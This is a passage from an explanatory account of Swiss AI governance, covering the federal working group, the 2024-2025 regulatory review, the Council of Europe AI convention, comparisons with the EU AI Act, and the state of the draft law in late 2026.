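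The resulting Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence keeps a list of public-sector projects and brings practitioners and experts together. According to OFCOM, by late 2022 federal offices used AI mainly to work more efficiently, for instance to recognise text or detect fraud, and to a lesser extent to prepare decisions. MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, had automated its pollen monitoring, but many other projects were still trials.

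Nearly five years after the working group had warned against fragmented solutions, the Federal Council was still looking for a better way to coordinate AI, despite the network. On 13 September 2024, it told the Department of Home Affairs and the Federal Chancellery to draft a proposal by the end of 2025 for stronger coordination of AI in the administration, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Confederation wishes to strengthen coordination of artificial intelligence in the administration* (2024). The existing bodies were to continue as usual in the meantime.

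### The dispute over a national AI strategy

Critics of the sector-by-sector approach wanted a common direction for the whole country. Curioni, Czornomaz and colleagues made this case in *Recommendations for an AI Strategy in Switzerland* before the working group delivered its report. The contributors, who included researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich and Idiap, wrote the paper for SATW's AI platform, but the academy did not put it through its usual review and took no responsibility for its content.

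Curioni and colleagues believed that Switzerland could lead in selected AI services and applications, but only with a structured approach to research and development. Many leading countries were investing heavily in AI, whereas in Switzerland it was one of many topics in the "Digital Switzerland" strategy. They wanted Switzerland to become a trusted place to store data and to make AI easier for small and medium-sized companies to use. They also proposed a body that would set ethical and safety requirements for AI systems and check that the systems met them.

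The verification body illustrates their objection well, because it would concern many fields and no single office would naturally propose it. The closest equivalent in the working group's plans was the study of a national testing facility, which came under cybersecurity and security policy.

The working group replied that AI was an essential part of digitalisation and that policy should not treat it as an isolated technology. Skills, data and research funding mattered for digitalisation in general, so AI policy belonged in "Digital Switzerland". The group also noted that national AI strategies had little in common. China aimed to lead the world by 2030 and was spending heavily on research, while Finland focused on using AI and on cooperation between business, universities and government. When the experts consulted on industry asked for a shared national vision, the group referred them to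 the planned guidelines and the digital strategy. According to SERI, "Digital Switzerland" and the foreign digital policy strategy for 2021–2024 then served as the frame of reference.

ZHET summarised the report without criticising the lack of a national strategy, and listed integrating AI policy into "Digital Switzerland" among the next steps. It also pointed to a September 2018 article in which Regina Surber and Daniel Stauffacher had called for an urgent public debate and for the authorities to engage with AI regulation. New work on international law and public opinion was progress by that standard, even without a national strategy.

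The group's reply is strongest on research. Swiss universities already set their own priorities successfully, and the experts thought a separate funding programme would make little sense because AI affects so many disciplines. The reply is weaker on tasks that no single office can handle. The officials responsible for the chapter on public administration warned that many other countries were already well ahead in planning and using AI, and that the gap would grow unless Switzerland made an intensive, coordinated effort. The guidelines don't apply to the companies and universities that develop most of the country's AI, so they could hardly provide the common direction that Curioni and colleagues wanted.

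## The second review of Swiss law, 2023–2026

On 22 November 2023, the Federal Council ordered a new review of the question the working group had answered in 2019. Officials again found that general Swiss law was a sound basis for dealing with AI, but this time they concluded that Switzerland also needed some new rules. The Federal Office of Justice is drafting them and plans to open the public consultation in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (28 October 2026).

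### Why the Council reopened the question

The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) gave the reasons for the review in its legal analysis, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). Since the 2019 report, companies and authorities had begun using AI in more fields, international bodies had been writing rules for it, and ChatGPT had made it a subject of general public interest. In parliament, Marcel Dobler submitted a postulate in 2023 calling for clarity about the legal position of AI. A postulate is a request for the Council to examine a subject and report on it.

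Two sets of international rules were close to completion when the Council acted. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Some other systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and most are subject to none. The Act also applies to Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there.

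The Council of Europe AI convention, adopted in May 2024, requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so. Fifty-seven countries negotiated the treaty under a Swiss chair. It exempts defence and contains no list of banned uses. Its provisions apply directly to public authorities, while each state must declare which measures it will take for private companies.

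The Council asked DETEC, through OFCOM, and the Department of Foreign Affairs, through its Europe Division, to present possible approaches by the end of 2024. It now wanted options for legislation rather than the stocktaking it had requested in 2018. The officials were to start from existing Swiss law, without a predetermined outcome, and identify approaches compatible with the AI Act and the convention, paying particular attention to fundamental rights and estimating the costs. OFCOM (BAKOM in German) presented the results in *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025).

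About 25 federal offices took part. The Federal Office of Justice, which had one of sixteen seats in the 2019 group, now belonged to the core team and wrote most of the legal analysis. OFCOM also held regular meetings open to anyone interested, including civil society organisations.

### General-purpose models and the 2019 premise

The working group had assumed that each AI system belonged to one context of application, but general-purpose models do not. BAKOM gives the example of GPT-4, which was trained on large amounts of data and can serve as the basis for many different applications. A single model of this kind can write text, process images and translate. The AI Act has separate rules for such models because its risk levels depend largely on what a system is for.

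The group's forecast that people would still have to combine the components of a system themselves hasn't held up either. In July 2026 Swiss IT Magazine reviewed Google AI Studio as a platform for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and having a model write it. Less than seven years after the forecast, developers can leave much of the design and assembly of software to a model.

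The group's legal view of AI as a tool whose user bears responsibility has held up better than its technical forecast, because people still decide what to use the software for and whether to rely on it. But the user of a general-purpose model often knows little about how the developer trained it, and the developer can't foresee every use.

OFCOM adopted the convention's definition of AI, whereas the 2019 group had refused to define it. Under the convention, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from explicit or implicit objectives how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. OFCOM used "AI application" for the use of AI in a particular context, and one application may contain several systems. This keeps the group's interest in applications without assuming that each system has only one application.

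### The legal analysis compared with the 2019 finding

The Bundesamt für Justiz confirmed that Swiss law applies fully to AI, but considered changes necessary if Switzerland ratified the convention, and more generally to deal with the challenges of AI. How its findings compare with those of 2019 varies by subject.

| Subject | Working group, 2019 | Second review, 2024–2025 | Earlier view |
|---|---|---|---|
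| Liability | General rules are sufficient | General rules are sufficient, but product liability needs modernising | Kept, with one qualification |
| Transparency | Revised data protection law and the duty to give reasons cover the main problems | Existing duties do not go far enough for the convention | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Existing law helps to some extent | The ban binds the state, but private discrimination is only partly covered | Qualified |
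| Oversight | Existing offices and courts apply existing law | New legal bases are needed for risk assessment and supervision | Dropped |

On liability, the officials still trusted the courts to reach fair results with the general rules of civil law. They again pointed to strict liability and compulsory insurance for cars and drones. They saw a need to modernise the Product Liability Act, but wanted to wait for the EU's revised directive on defective products. An EU proposal on liability for AI might have made claims easier to enforce, but the officials saw no sense in adopting it without moving closer to the AI Act. Criminal law seemed suitable for intentional offences, but it was less clear how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the user of an opaque system.

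The change on transparency is larger. BAKOM suggested creating a public register of the AI systems the state uses and extending the duty to inform people from fully automated decisions to partly automated ones. A bank customer could then learn that software had helped assess a loan application even if a loan officer made the final decision. The Data Protection Act does not guarantee this. The officials considered the Act sufficient for data protection for the time being, but objected to relying on it for transparency in general.

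The officials were more cautious about discrimination. They acknowledged that the law covers discrimination by private parties only piecemeal, a weakness illustrated in the 2019 example of the lender. A minimal implementation of the convention would not extend the constitutional guarantees, and only a more ambitious one might create new rights against companies. The applicants in that example could therefore still have no remedy.

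On oversight, the convention requires a framework for assessing the risks and effects of AI systems, as well as effective supervision of compliance. Swiss law has only isolated elements of this, such as the data protection impact assessment. The officials therefore saw a need for new legislation, unlike the 2019 group.

The difference comes partly from the standard of comparison. The working group asked whether existing law could handle the problems it identified. The second review mainly compared Swiss law with a treaty, and a country can fall short of a treaty without suffering any harm. But the officials also expected better transparency to make existing rules on responsibility, discrimination and data protection more effective. People who don't know that software influenced a decision will rarely challenge it, so there is a practical argument for change even without the convention.

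Copyright had become more pressing. Lawyers disputed whether training an AI system on protected works required permission, and OFCOM expected a need for regulation whichever view prevailed. If permission is required, developers need a lawful way to train their models; otherwise, lawmakers have to consider other ways to protect authors' interests. The officials still saw no need for new rules in patent law, as in 2019.

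The legal analysis excludes cantonal and municipal law. This is a considerable gap because the cantons run most schools, police forces and hospitals and would have to implement the convention in their own areas.

### What the federal offices said in 2024

For the sector overview, OFCOM sent a questionnaire to 66 federal offices in spring 2024, and 41 replied. The survey reached more of the administration than the 2019 review, which had been more selective and more detailed and had sometimes drawn on outside experts. The 2024 survey was purely internal, so offices were again describing their own work.

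In the separate overview of existing and planned rules, BAKOM found similar problems across the various fields: a lack of transparency, decisions that people could not trace, data protection and discrimination. The 2019 group had described almost the same problems in its chapter on general law, but the offices had since changed their opinion of how to solve them.

Most of the 41 offices thought that a purely sector-by-sector approach was not enough, and 80 per cent were open to a common approach. They argued that separate rules could contradict each other, that some fields would get rules too late, and that sharing expertise would be more efficient. In 2019, the offices had seen a need for additional action in only three of 37 action areas. The two results are not directly comparable, because the offices were assessing their own tasks in 2019 and the system as a whole in 2024. Even so, the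 2024 survey is strong evidence against leaving everything to the sectors, since it comes from the officials who would have to carry out that approach.

Some offices had already moved beyond observation:

- **Finance.** In 2019 the finance department saw no need for new rules. By 2024 its State Secretariat for International Finance was reviewing the legal framework for AI, and the financial supervisor FINMA was already dealing with AI risks in its supervision.
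- **Police.** The Federal Office of Police was buying a new fingerprint identification system and had included rules on the responsible use of AI in the contract.
- **Statistics.** The Federal Statistical Office was including AI in a complete revision of its ordinances.
- **Energy.** The Federal Office of Energy was reviewing AI activities and foreign practice to identify possible measures.

These examples show that the sector-by-sector approach produced rules but was uneven, because a contract with one supplier protects people differently than an ordinance does.

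### The comparison with 20 countries

OFCOM also examined AI regulation in 20 countries on six continents between spring and autumn 2024 and found no dominant approach. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred to regulate by sector, while Canada, Brazil and South Korea were working on laws for all sectors. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for private companies. Outside the EU, very few countries had binding AI rules in force.

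Switzerland was therefore not unusual in having no AI law, but most of the countries had a national AI strategy or action plan, which Switzerland lacked. The comparison is of limited use for counting national preferences, because six of the 20 countries are EU members and share the AI Act. BAKOM found that all 20 governments recognised a need to act on AI regulation.

### The options and the decision of February 2025

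OFCOM judged the options by three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a place for innovation, protecting fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and increasing public trust in AI. Each option builds on the previous one.

| Option | Duties for companies | Supervision and coordination | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue by sector | Only where a particular field needs them | Existing authorities, no overall coordination | Gaps and contradictions on common problems |
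| Ratify the convention, minimal version | Lighter than for the state | Existing authorities, mainly with powers to investigate | Less complete protection of fundamental rights |
| Ratify the convention, wider version | Similar to those of the state | Possible powers to decide and impose penalties, possibly a new coordinating office | More requirements for business |
| Ratify and follow the AI Act | Detailed product rules by level of risk | New or expanded authorities | Heavy regulation and new barriers to imports from outside the EU |

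The main argument for following the AI Act was trade. Switzerland and the EU have an agreement under which each recognises the other's product tests. It covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial goods by value, and the AI Act affects 12 of its 20 product sectors when the products contain AI. OFCOM expected Swiss manufacturers of high-risk products to need a second assessment from a body in the EU from August 2027. Copying the AI Act would not by itself remove this need, because the EU would also have to consent to extending the agreement, which OFCOM thought possible in 2028 at the earliest. The EU had already refused to update the agreement's chapter on medical devices after introducing new rules in 2021.

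OFCOM could not give a reliable estimate of the costs for Switzerland. It cited an EU estimate as a guide to the most extensive option: compliance would cost up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk systems, plus 2 to 5 per cent for conformity assessments. Continuing to regulate by sector would probably be cheapest, but OFCOM thought this approach could meet the three aims only with difficulty.

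On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council discussed the options, decided to ratify the convention and instructed the Department of Justice and Police to draft a bill with DETEC, Foreign Affairs and other offices. The Swiss Federal Chancellery gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for the consultation. Legal changes were to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, according to the Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. Albert Rösti, the head of DETEC, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. Parliament must still approve ratification, and voters can demand a referendum on it.

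As in 2019, the government prefers to change the law field by field, favours technology-neutral rules and rejects a comprehensive AI law. But it now accepts some rules for AI across all fields, and an international obligation to maintain them. It also plans to regulate transparency and discrimination as problems common to all fields. Of the options that OFCOM presented, the decision comes closest to the minimal version of ratification.

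### Arguments for and against this course

economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation of Swiss companies, supported the decision, calling the approach far-sighted and particularly welcoming industry agreements and voluntary declarations alongside legislation. It quoted OFCOM's statement that technology-neutral Swiss law offered a stable foundation. But in the next sentence of its report, OFCOM wrote that changes were already necessary and that the existing framework could not satisfactorily meet the three aims. The quoted statement supports keeping existing law but gives little indication of how much to add to it.

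Many of the companies OFCOM consulted feared the bureaucracy of the AI Act and wanted to wait and see how EU countries applied it. They also opposed Swiss rules that were stricter than the EU's or differed from them. Companies did not all agree, though, and very few answered OFCOM's questionnaire on the effects of the AI Act. The argument about bureaucracy is weaker for exporters, since they have to follow the EU rules anyway. It matters more for companies that sell only in Switzerland, but OFCOM could not estimate how many there are.

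The main objection from civil society concerned discrimination by AI. In 2024 a broad coalition organised by AlgorithmWatch, a group that examines automated decision-making, called on the Council to act on it. A law aimed mainly at the state would not address much of this problem, because private companies make many decisions about jobs, credit and insurance. OFCOM concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not satisfy the convention in the private sector. The voluntary measures that economiesuisse welcomed can therefore supplement binding rules but not replace them.

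Legal scholarship gives some support to both sides. Christen, Mader and colleagues rejected a general AI law in 2020, which favours the Council's sector-specific approach. They also doubted the use of data protection law against discrimination, which is a reason for the bill to include separate rules on equal treatment.

Capacity is a further difficulty, because sector-specific legislation requires many offices to develop expertise in AI. Most of the offices that answered the 2024 survey already doubted that they had enough. According to Swiss IT Magazine, the federal administration dropped two planned measures from its AI strategy in September 2026 because it had only two million francs for them.

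### The state of the draft in late 2026

The government will miss its deadline of the end of 2026. On 28 October the Council took note of the progress and of OFCOM's first results, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Cantons, parties and associations can comment on the draft in a consultation planned for spring 2027, before the Council sends a bill to parliament.

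The outline follows the 2025 decision. General rules would cover only matters of fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, while other changes would go into sectoral laws where possible. It is still undecided how far the duties would extend to private companies, whether people would have to be told about partly automated decisions, and which authorities could impose penalties.

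OFCOM published two documents in October, neither of which creates binding duties. One is a new report on current and planned measures in individual sectors, based on surveys of all federal offices. The other is a guide to writing an AI code, intended for associations and companies that want to adopt voluntary measures.

Meanwhile, members of parliament were asking about AI risks that span sectors. In October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members of the National Council, the larger chamber, from all parliamentary groups wanted the international AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027 to concentrate on global AI risks. In November, the Federal Council opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared some of the concerns behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum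 KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).
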